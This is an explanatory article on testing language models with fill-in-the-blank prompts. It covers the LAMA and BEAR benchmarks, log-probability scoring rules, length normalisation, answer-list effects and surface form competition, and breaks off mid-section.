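# Testing language models for commonsense knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts

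## The fill-in-the-blank test and the claim built on it

A cloze probe tests a language model by having it fill a gap in a sentence and scoring the word it predicts. Since about 2019, researchers have used these probes to find out which facts a model has learned from text, including commonsense facts such as "ravens can fly", "birds have feathers" and "bananas are yellow". The method requires no further training of the model, only a sentence with a gap and a list of right answers.

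In a fill-in-the-blank test, a model is given a sentence such as "Most bananas are [MASK]." and ranks the words that could replace [MASK]. The tester hopes to find "yellow" at the top. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) used this sentence to test whether models associate objects with the colours people see on them. Early models often failed such tests. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave RoBERTa-large, a widely used model of the time, a longer prompt beginning "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", and the model ranked "green" first. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) hid the colour word in "The ___ banana is tasty" and found that "yellow" was not among the top three colours from RoBERTa-large or from the large version of BERT, the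 Google model on which RoBERTa builds.

How the ranking is produced from the sentence determines whether "green" shows that the model lacks the fact, and whether "yellow" would have shown that the model has it.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and each gap in a prompt holds one token. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, and the model splits other words into parts. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" plus "##ing".

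For the position of the gap, the network produces a list of numbers that summarises the surrounding text. A learned matrix turns that list into one raw score *s* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w | context) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Every token gets some probability, however small, and some token always ranks highest. A cloze probe therefore produces an answer even when the model has no relevant information.

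The numbers that produce those scores are set during training, which comes in two main kinds. BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, randomly picked 15% of the token positions in each stretch of text and trained the network to predict the original tokens there. They replaced 80% of those tokens with the mask symbol. They swapped the rest for random tokens or left them unchanged, because the mask symbol would not appear in the tasks people later used the model for. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all.

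An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-3, learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

p(w_1, …, w_N) = Π_t p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

This kind of model doesn't use the text after a gap, so a tester who wants to read its answer directly from the next token has to put the gap at the end of the prompt. The prompt "Most bananas are" works for both kinds of model.

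Both kinds of training reward a model for predicting the word the writer used, with no separate term for truth. This usually makes little difference, since writers say many true things. But writers also tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual (the reporting bias in Shwartz and Choi's title), and a model that imitates them well will do the same.

### From readability to knowledge

Wilson L. Taylor coined the word "cloze" in 1953, after the principle of closure in Gestalt psychology, by which people mentally complete an unfinished shape. According to Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, Taylor wanted a better measure of how readable a text is. Existing formulas relied on features such as sentence length and the number of short words. Taylor thought readability also depended on what readers already knew and how far the text matched their expectations,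 so measuring it should involve readers.

The standard procedure is to delete every *n*th word, often every fifth, seventh or twelfth, from a passage of around 300 words. Readers write their guesses in the blanks, which are all the same length so that they give no clue to the missing words. Only the original word counts as correct. A higher pooled score across readers means the passage is more readable.

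By 1956 Taylor was suggesting that the same scores could measure the readers instead, including their comprehension and existing knowledge. Špetla and Foltýnek describe a decades-long dispute about what a cloze score measures. In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll objected that people can earn cloze scores even on meaningless material, as long as the grammatical cues are there. Much of the reply consisted of experiments on whether readers use context from beyond the sentence with the gap. Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 such studies, all but three of which found that they do. These results are a fair answer to the charge that cloze tests only local redundancy, but they don't show how much of any given score comes from understanding and how much from familiar patterns of wording. The same question arises with language models.

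The name "cloze" fits BERT's training better than it fits a prompt such as "Most bananas are [MASK]." Taylor distinguished the cloze procedure, in which the deletions are mechanical, from the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which an examiner picks the words to delete in order to check particular points of knowledge (Matuschak reproduces the passage in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure"). BERT's training uses random masking, so it is close to Taylor's procedure, which Devlin and colleagues cite as their inspiration. The banana prompt is the sort of sentence-completion test that Taylor was contrasting with cloze.

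### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) made the claim that gave cloze probes their present role. A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To fill one from text, engineers need a series of programs that find the names, work out which names refer to the same thing and extract the relations, and errors accumulate at each step. Petroni and colleagues asked whether an unmodified language model could serve as a knowledge base instead. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the masked object in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Florence" in "Dante was born in ___".

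They called their test LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis, and drew its facts from four sources.

Google-RE is a set of facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia; LAMA uses its places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx supplies triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, covering 41 relations such as "capital of" with at most 1,000 facts each. For both sources, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, a sentence pattern with slots for the subject and the answer. ConceptNet is the source that matters most for common sense. It grew out of a project that collected everyday statements, so instead of a template, LAMA uses a collected sentence that contains both subject and object, and masks the object. Petroni and colleagues also rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as statements such as "The theory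 of relativity was developed by ___."

Petroni and colleagues tested six models. Two of them, fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL, predict from left to right and were trained on only 103 million words. Two were versions of ELMo, which combines a forward and a backward model; one was trained on 800 million words and the other on 5.5 billion. The last two were the small and large versions of BERT. Because the models differed in both design and training data, the results do not show which of the two caused the differences in performance, and Petroni and colleagues did not set out to show this.

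The measure is precision at 1 (P@1), the percentage of items on which the model's top-ranked candidate is correct, here averaged over relations. A frequency baseline, included for comparison, ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation.

| | ConceptNet | T-REx | Google-RE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 11,458 | 34,039 | 5,527 | 305 |
| Number of relations | 16 | 41 | 3 | – |
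| P@1, frequency baseline | 4.8 | 22.0 | 4.4 | – |
| P@1, fairseq-fconv | 3.6 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| P@1, Transformer-XL | 5.7 | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| P@1, ELMo | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| P@1, ELMo 5.5B | 6.2 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| P@1, BERT-base | 15.6 | 31.1 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| P@1, BERT-large | 19.2 | 32.3 | 10.5 | 17.4 |

On commonsense facts, BERT-large scored 19.2, four times the baseline. On T-REx, it scored 32.3, but the baseline also rose, to 22.0, and every model except BERT-large and BERT-base scored below it. The baseline is demanding because it takes its counts from the test facts themselves, which the models could not do. Even so, it shows how well a guesser can do on T-REx without looking at the subject.

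The T-REx average also combines very different scores. Only two of the 41 relations pair each subject with one object and each object with one subject, as with countries and capitals. On these, BERT-large scored 74.5 against a baseline of 1.8, which is hard to explain by guessing a popular answer. On the 16 relations in which subjects and objects can each have several partners, it scored 24.3 and the baseline 22.0.

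In 2019, the comparison with systems built for the purpose impressed readers. A trained relation extractor, given the sentences that state the facts and generous help in matching names, scored 33.8 on T-REx and 7.6 on Google-RE. BERT-large came within two points of the first score and beat the second, with no training for the task. On the SQuAD questions, it did much worse than a dedicated question-answering system, which scored 37.5. The gap narrowed when the right word only had to appear in the top ten, with BERT-large scoring 57.1 and the dedicated system 63.5.

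All these figures, including the 19.2, are too old to show what language models can do now. BERT-large has 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and models soon grew to hundreds of times that size. By 2022 Liu and colleagues were reporting that the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, shown five worked examples first, named the right colour for more than 80% of objects that have one typical colour, compared with 43% for RoBERTa-large. The 2019 definition is less dated, and people still infer from a correct completion that the model knows the fact.

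### What the inference assumes

Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT-large's good results do not mean it gets them for the right reasons. It had trained on Wikipedia, so it had probably seen the sentences behind the Google-RE facts, and it could have learned from them only which object words tend to appear near which subject words. Consistent with this concern, they found that BERT-large did better on T-REx facts whose object appeared often in its training text, but no better when the subject appeared often. This is only a correlation, and a model that had really stored the facts might show it too.

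To get from a P@1 score to a statement about what a model knows, four things have to hold:

1. The wording is neutral. The template asks for the fact without steering the model towards or away from the answer.
2. The candidate set is fair. The answers that the evaluator allows include the good ones and do not make the right one too easy to hit.
3. The answer key is right. The word it counts as correct is correct, and the words it counts as wrong are wrong.
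4. A top-ranked token reflects a stored fact. The model puts the word first because of something it has learned about this subject.

No one in this literature claims that the wording of prompts is perfectly neutral. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates gave better or worse results for some relations, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models know. Paik and colleagues call hand-written templates inherently imperfect. Some sentences are also bad questions. In *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing*, Qasemi, Kezar and colleagues (2022) require that the answer be a single word that a reader can determine from the context. They point out that without human scores on the same items, one cannot tell whether the model is weak or the sentence is unreasonable. Their example of an unreasonable sentence is "The clock is ahead", with a word missing.

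The size of the candidate set varies widely from study to study. LAMA ranks the roughly 21,000 tokens that all six models share, and excludes facts whose object is longer than one token. Paik and colleagues allow eleven colours. A random guess is right one time in eleven on their test and almost never on LAMA, so the same P@1 would mean quite different things on the two tests.

Petroni and colleagues print ten randomly chosen ConceptNet items with BERT-large's top five answers. Its first answer matches the answer key on only one of them, that ravens can "fly". For "Birds have ___", its first answer is "wings", and the keyed answer, "feathers", comes third. For "Time is ___", its first answer is "short", and the keyed answer is "finite". In seven of the nine misses, the keyed word is in the top five, and several of the words ranked above it are good answers. Ten items are too few to correct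 the score of 19.2, but they suggest that a fair number of sensible answers were marked wrong.

A faulty key of this kind makes a model look worse than it is, while a failure of the fourth assumption makes it look better. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, ran a similar test on BERT with 37 ConceptNet relations. "Made of" was one of its best, with the right material in the top ten for more than half the items. But "wood" was in the top ten for most of the 100 subjects they sampled, and "metal" and "glass" for more than 70 of them. Ranking "wood" highly for most subjects produces a hit whenever the answer is wood, but it is a bad error for a subject like butter. They also gave BERT-large the same subject words in two templates, one asking for a synonym and one for an antonym, and the top answer was the same word in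 58% of cases.

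## How a model's predictions are turned into a score

A fill-in-the-blank test needs one rule for turning the model's probabilities into an answer and another for turning thousands of answers into a score, such as BERT-large's 19.2. Researchers disagree about both rules, and the choice of rule can change accuracy by about 30 percentage points even when the models and questions are the same.

### Reading the gap directly

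The simplest case is a masked model and an answer of one token. The tester puts the mask symbol in the gap, runs the network once and takes the softmax at that position. The score of a candidate *a* is

score(a) = log p(a | text before the gap, text after the gap)

and the candidate with the highest score is the model's answer. Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged, and it lets the tester add numbers instead of multiplying them. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable words.

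For an autoregressive model, the tester reads the next token after the prompt:

score(a) = log p(a | text before the gap)

Petroni and colleagues take their left-to-right models' predictions from only the words before the gap, even when the template continues after it. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) discusses one such template: "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". BERT uses the word "religion" when it predicts the missing word, but Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv could not. Some of BERT's lead on LAMA may come from this difference.

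A bigger limitation is that the answer has to be a single token. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked the names of 194 United Nations member countries and found that RoBERTa splits 88% of them into multiple tokens. "Togo" is one token in the lower-case version of BERT and two in the version that keeps capitals. A tester using RoBERTa-base would have to discard 63% of the facts in an average LAMA relation.

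### Scoring whole sentences

The alternative is to write each candidate into the sentence and ask which complete sentence the model finds most probable. For an autoregressive model, this takes the logarithm of the product given earlier:

log p(w_1, …, w_N) = Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

The words before the candidate are the same in every version and add the same amount to each score, so the scores differ only because of the candidate and the words after it. With this method, the blank can be anywhere in the sentence and the answer can be any length.

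A masked model has no such formula. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The tester masks one token, records the log-probability of the original token given all the others, restores it, and moves on to the next. The score is the sum:

PLL(S) = Σ_t log p(s_t | all tokens of S except s_t)

This goes wrong when a word has several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". When the mask covers "so", the other two pieces are still in view, and hardly any other token could come before them. Each piece is easy to predict from the rest, so the word gets a high score even in a sentence where a souvenir would be a surprise. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, repaired this by masking the target token together with any later tokens of the same word:

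PLL_l2r(S) = Σ_w Σ_t log p(s_{w,t} | S without tokens t, t+1, … of word w)

The model now has to predict "so" from the rest of the sentence alone, then "##uven" given "so", then "##ir" given both.

They tested the repair on short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir." Longer sentences should on average be less probable, but under the original measure BERT's scores rose with the number of tokens. Under the repaired measure they no longer did. It also gave rare words lower scores and agreed much better with GPT-2's ordinary log-probabilities. Masking all of a word's tokens every time also worked, but it penalised split words too heavily.

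On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, the repair raised RoBERTa-base from 85.4 to 86.7 and BERT-base from 84.2 to 84.7. These gains are small, but the two sentences in a BLiMP pair differ very little. A cloze probe that compares a one-token answer with a three-token answer is more exposed to the fault. Even with the repair, the number of masks still reveals how many tokens the word has.

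*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) also adds masks after the target token, but because a single mask could underestimate the scores of words split into several tokens. Kauf and Ivanova measured the opposite effect, overestimation. The 2025 paper scores each task with one mask and with six and keeps the better result, which gives the model two attempts at every task.

### Why the scores of a masked model can contradict each other

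A masked model's predictions for different gaps may not fit any single set of sentence probabilities (a joint distribution), so even the repaired measure is not the logarithm of a sentence's probability.

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example with two-word sentences in which each word is "yes" or "no". Suppose a model estimates a probability of 0.9 that the second word is "yes", and 0.9 that the first word is "yes" if the second is. The sentence "yes yes" then has probability 0.81. If the model starts with the first word instead and estimates 0.1 at both steps, the same sentence has probability 0.01. Each estimate is a valid probability, but they can't all be right, because both orders should give the same result.

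*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a counting argument to explain why a masked model's predictions can contradict one another. A joint distribution over sentences of length L with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. A model that predicts one masked token at a time has L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). For two-word sentences with a two-word vocabulary, the joint distribution has three free numbers and the masked model has four. In a consistent model, three of those four would determine the last, but the network computes it separately. An autoregressive model has exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word, so it is consistent even before training.

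Young and colleagues measured the contradictions using 7,431 sets of four word pairs that could fill the same place in a sentence, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link the words in each set, and any seven determine the eighth. In RoBERTa-large, the eighth probability differed from the value implied by the others by 0.79 on the log scale, a factor of about 2.2. The researchers built the sets automatically and expect other constructions to give somewhat different figures. They also tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that fills in masked stretches of text. When they masked the same question in two ways, UL2 gave different answers on 14% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

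When several tokens are masked at once, BERT predicts each one independently of its predictions for the others. In "___ ___ is a city in California", it may give high probability to "San" and "Los" in the first gap and to "Francisco" and "Angeles" in the second, and multiplying these probabilities makes "San Angeles" look plausible. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) tested adjacent pairs of tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. On image captions and similar short sentences, BERT-base had a perplexity of 74.7 when they multiplied its two predictions, and 21.6 when they fitted a joint distribution to its predictions with only one token masked.

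Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in a row of masks over several steps, and they predict the tokens within each step independently of one another. When an answer has several tokens, a model's score can depend on how many steps the tester allows and the order in which the masks are filled.

These problems don't affect the simplest cloze probe, where every candidate is a single token that fills the same gap. All the probabilities then come from one softmax, so the ranking is coherent. The problems arise when a tester adds up predictions from several gaps.

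### Long answers and short ones

Suppose a model has to complete "Most bananas are", and the candidates are "yellow" and "light brown". In this invented case, "yellow" is one token with log-probability −3.0. "Light brown" is two tokens, at −2.4 and −1.2. The answer depends on how the tester treats length:

| Rule | "yellow" | "light brown" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.0 | −3.6 | yellow |
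| Sum divided by number of tokens | −3.0 | −1.8 | light brown |
| Sum divided by number of characters | −0.50 | −0.33 | light brown |

The sum of an answer's token log-probabilities corresponds to how often the model would continue with that answer, which is 5.0% of the time for "yellow" and 2.7% for "light brown". But each additional token lowers the sum, whatever the question. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) has items where "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, so the sum favours "moves" because it is shorter.

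Averaging has its own bias toward long words, because their later tokens are often nearly certain once the first is known, which pulls the average up. Wiland and colleagues point out that "souvenir" can have a higher average than the one-token "gift" because "##ir" is almost certain after "so" and "##uven". In their experiments, summing gave better accuracy than averaging, and they recommend summing for both kinds of model.

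In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) narrowly favoured dividing by the number of characters. They used different criteria, namely how steadily scores rise during training, how clearly scores differ from chance and how stable the ranking of models is. Their answer options also include longer texts, whereas Wiland and colleagues' answers are mostly names. The penalty for length matters more when answers vary widely in length.

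The best rule also varies by test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four rules on 15 models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters gave the highest score for all 15. On OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, a rule that corrects for how probable an answer is without the question gave the highest score for all 15. On yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters slightly helped some models, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

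Recent work has not settled on a convention for scoring answers with more than one token. *Byte Language Models* (2026) sums the log-probabilities, *LUMOS* (2026) averages them over tokens, and *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of physical common sense in over 100 languages, normalises by length in bytes. The choice can matter a great deal. The three rules in *Consistency Without Alignment* picked the same option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. Colour probes mostly avoid the problem because "yellow" and "brown" are common words that usually have their own tokens, but it returns if the tester allows longer answers such as "light brown".

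### BEAR: one test for both kinds of model

Wiland and colleagues' test, BEAR, scores whole sentences. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, the tester writes one sentence for each candidate city and scores each sentence, using log-likelihood for an autoregressive model and Kauf and Ivanova's corrected measure for a masked one. In the BEAR paper's illustration, the sentence with Kampala scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. The model gets the fact right because Kampala scores highest.

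The test has 7,731 facts from Wikidata, covering 60 relations with three templates each. Most relations have between 5 and 25 possible answers. Within a relation, each answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the most common answer, a strategy that scored 22.0 on LAMA's T-REx facts. Random guessing scores 4.7%. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects that give the answer away, such as the Apple Watch in a question about its manufacturer.

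Masked and autoregressive models of the same size score similarly when they take the same test. Among models with roughly 350 million parameters, the masked models RoBERTa-large and BERT-large scored 21.5% and 19.9%, while the autoregressive models OPT and GPT-2 scored 19.6% and 19.0%. Later autoregressive models were much larger, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 66.9%.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran BEAR on newer models, using five templates per relation. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 62.2%, Gemma 3 (12 billion) scored 53.9% and Qwen3.5 (9 billion) scored 51.0%. The older Gemma (7 billion) scored 62.4%. Its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it holds more facts, because only the three newer models were tuned to follow instructions, and tuning may have changed how they score bare statements.

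Wiland and colleagues also tried scoring only the answer's tokens in masked models, which for a one-token answer is the same as the LAMA readout. Accuracy fell significantly. A likely reason is that the full score also includes how well "Uganda" fits a sentence that already contains "Kampala", which is further evidence about the same fact. But computing the full score for a ten-token sentence with 25 candidates takes about 250 runs of the network, while LAMA needs one.

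BEAR does not cover general common sense. Wiland and colleagues even dropped the relation between an object and its material, because Wikidata often lists only a few of an object's materials, so correct answers missing from its list would have counted as errors.

### What the final number hides

Precision at 1 is the usual summary. LAMA averages it first within each relation and then across the R relations, where relation r has N_r facts:

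P@1 = (1/R) Σ_r (1/N_r) Σ_i [1 if the top candidate for fact i is correct, otherwise 0]

This formula gives a relation with fifty facts the same weight as one with a thousand. When a subject has several right answers, Petroni and colleagues score each one after removing the others from the ranking, but they can remove only the answers listed in their data.

P@1 (precision at 1) considers only the model's top prediction. A model that gives "yellow" 51% and "green" 49% gets the same credit as one that gives "yellow" 99%. This matters for objects with several typical colours, where people's answers are also spread across colours. Two other measures compare the model's whole list of colours with people's.

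Rank correlation asks whether the model puts the colours in the same order as people do. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a colour's two ranks and *n* is the number of colours. Kendall's τ instead takes every pair of colours and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. Both run from −1 to 1.

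Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For a human distribution P and a model distribution Q, let M be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no colour in common.

The measures can disagree about which model is better. In this invented example, people describe apples as red, green or yellow, and two models predict the same three colours:

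| | Red | Green | Yellow | P@1 | ρ | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

Model A's predictions about apple colours are nearly right, but it fails on P@1. Model B gets full marks on both P@1 and ρ while giving almost no probability to green. Model A scores better than model B only on the divergence.

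Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. With eleven colours, it also depends on whether purple ranks above grey for a banana, although people have no real opinion on that. Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't show which colour is wrong. It also ignores how similar colours are, so moving probability from red to orange raises the divergence as much as moving it from red to blue. A model can also have a low average divergence but many wrong first choices, as model A does.

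### Cloze scoring and lettered multiple choice

Much of today's cloze scoring uses multiple-choice tests. The tester appends each answer option to the question separately, so the prompt never includes the other options, and then compares the options' log-probabilities. Gu and colleagues trace this format to the evaluation of GPT-3. The competing format lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability.

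*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same questions in both formats, without worked examples, and divided the cloze scores by the number of tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent, next to the score for random guessing.

| Test | Lettered | Cloze | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | 25 |
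| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | 25 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | 50 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | 50 |

All five tests involve common sense or elementary science, but neither format gives higher scores on all of them. Lee and colleagues attribute this to differences in the kind of question. Many CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA questions, such as those beginning "Which of the following", only make sense when the options are shown. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the natural continuation of a passage, which is close to what an autoregressive model does in training. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps between formats but often did not close them.

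A low score in the lettered format can mean that the model has not learned to connect a letter with an option. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, through training. Its lettered answers on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though its cloze score showed some knowledge before then. The lettered score later overtook the cloze score.

Cloze scoring can greatly understate what strong models can do. In the same work, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 93.7% of the harder questions in ARC, a school science test, right when it answered by letter, and 69.0% with cloze scoring. The lettered format lets the model compare options and rule some out, so not all of the difference is due to recall. But cloze scoring also can't deal properly with an option such as "none of the above", and it puts a correct answer in unusual words at a disadvantage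 against more ordinary phrases.

Scoring a model by the letter it picks introduces different errors. For *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random answers, one of them arbitrarily marked correct. Knowledge could not help, and guessing would score 25%. They put five worked examples before each question and moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the question. Some models then had median scores above 95% because they followed the pattern of letters. Models can't exploit such a pattern in cloze scoring, because the options have no order.

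Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use cloze scoring mainly for small models and for models that have not been tuned to follow instructions. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports cloze accuracy for CommonsenseQA and seven other tests. It leaves tests answered by letter out of its main results because all its billion-parameter models scored at chance on them. *Global PIQA* uses cloze scoring for untuned models and has tuned models write out an answer.

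Qian and colleagues compared the formats on 13 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on Finnish or Norwegian text. Cloze won 76% of its pairings with other formats, against 20% for letters. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, a shift they call suggestive because there were so few models. In one case study, they scored six models with two complete set-ups that differed in format, length correction and several other choices. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was −0.6, so the set-ups agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs of models.

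For small models, some developers have stopped asking which answer comes first. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of openly released models, compares them by bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower scores are better, and "yellow" with a log-probability of −3.0 scores 0.72. The measure can show progress long before the model ranks the correct answer first. But it doesn't include the wrong answers, so a model can also improve its score by getting better at predicting text in general, even if "green" becomes as much more likely as "yellow" does.

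## The list of allowed answers

A cloze probe ranks only the words that the tester allows to compete. Changing that list can change the model's answer while the model stays the same. Suppose a masked model completes "Most bananas are [MASK]." with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Share among eleven colours | Probability with "bananas" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ripe | 0.20 | – | – | – |
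| sweet | 0.12 | – | – | – |
| green | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.012 | 5.0 |
| yellow | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 12.5 |
| brown | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 2.5 |
| eight other colours together | 0.01 | 0.08 | – | – |
| all other words, none above 0.20 | 0.55 | – | – | – |

If any word in the vocabulary is allowed, the model's answer is "ripe". That is true of most bananas in a shop, but it counts as an error because the answer key has "yellow". If only eleven colour words are allowed, the answer is "green". If the tester also divides each colour's probability by its probability when "bananas" is hidden, the answer is "yellow".

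The sentence "Most bananas are" can be completed with many words that aren't colours. It becomes a question about colour when the allowed answers are all colours, so the list helps define the question, even though the template may seem to define it alone.

For masked models, Paik and colleagues keep the probabilities of their eleven colours and rescale them to add up to one. This doesn't change the colours' order, but it obscures how little probability they had originally. In the banana example, their probabilities added up to 0.13, and rescaling increases green's lead over yellow from 0.01 to 0.08.

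### One token per answer, from a shared vocabulary

Petroni and colleagues limited LAMA's answers to the roughly 21,000 tokens that its six models share. They did this because the models' own vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo, and a longer list makes it harder for the right word to come first. They also allowed only one-token answers, because filling several gaps requires extra settings, such as a correction for length, that would partly determine the score.

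These are good reasons for comparing six models, but the restrictions remove many facts. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of Google-RE's five relations because most answers had several tokens. Wiland and colleagues found that a one-token rule would exclude 27% and 32% of country names for the two versions of BERT. With RoBERTa-base, the rule would remove 90% of LAMA's facts about countries' capitals and every fact about which instrument a musician plays.

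The remaining facts tend to have common answers, because those usually have their own token. Because the list is shared, each model's score also depends on the other models in the study. Adding a seventh model with an unusual vocabulary would shorten the list for the other six, which could change BERT-large's P@1.

Tests of visual knowledge have used answer lists of very different lengths. In *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, Hagström and Johansson (2022) gave the same models two tests. Memory Colors asks for the colour of 109 objects and allows eleven answers. Visual Property Norms asks about parts, materials and other visible features, and allows 614 answers, each a single BERT token. CLIP-BERT-explicit, a model trained on images as well as text, came first on Memory Colors but scored below most of the others on Visual Property Norms. The two tests also ask different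 questions, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to list length alone.

### When synonyms and spellings compete

A long list creates another problem, because several words on it may mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are good answers that aren't among the options. Because all the probabilities add up to one, these answers take probability away from "whirlpool bath", an effect called surface form competition, and "puddle" may end up with the highest probability among the options.

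Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned the idea into a quantity. Let G(a) be the set of all strings that mean the same as option *a*, including *a* itself. The amount of competition is then

SFC = Σ_a [P(G(a) | question) − P(a | question)]

In one sample item from Petroni and colleagues, competition among the allowed answers changed the result. Asked what position Pope Clement VII held, BERT-large gave "cardinal" a log-probability of −2.4, "Pope" −2.5 and "pope" −2.6, or probabilities of about 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. The answer key has "pope", so the item counts as an error, although the two spellings together have considerably more probability than "cardinal". BERT-large also completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", where the key has "dog".

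The colour probes by Paik and colleagues and by Hagström and Johansson list "grey" as an answer but leave out "gray". Suppose a model completes "Most elephants are" with probabilities of 0.050 for "gray", 0.045 for "brown" and 0.040 for "grey". On a list without "gray", the model's answer is "brown". The tester can fix this by adding the probabilities of the two spellings, but this method requires listing every variant, which is rarely possible outside a small set like the colours.

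Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore give a way to tell when competition cannot matter. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options and call the total PMA. The probability outside the list is 1 − PMA. If

1 − PMA < P(top option) − P(second option)

then even giving all the outside probability to the second option would not put it first. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, only 0.10 lies outside the list and the gap is 0.20, so the answer is safe.

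The banana example fails this check badly, because 0.87 of the probability is outside the list and green leads yellow by only 0.01. Much of the 0.87 is on words such as "ripe" and "sweet", which are not colours, so the failure does not show that competition caused the wrong answer. But if "golden" counts as a kind of yellow, a probability of just 0.02 on it would put yellow ahead of green.

Competition explains fewer errors than one might expect. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, including several versions of GPT-3. When the prompt listed the options by letter and gave one worked example, every model put nearly all its probability on the options, but accuracy did not always rise. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, neither tuned to follow instructions, were making mistakes for other reasons. In some tests, they were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, even though the options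 then received the least probability.

### Correcting for answers that are likely anyway

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't need a list of synonyms. It compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral string:

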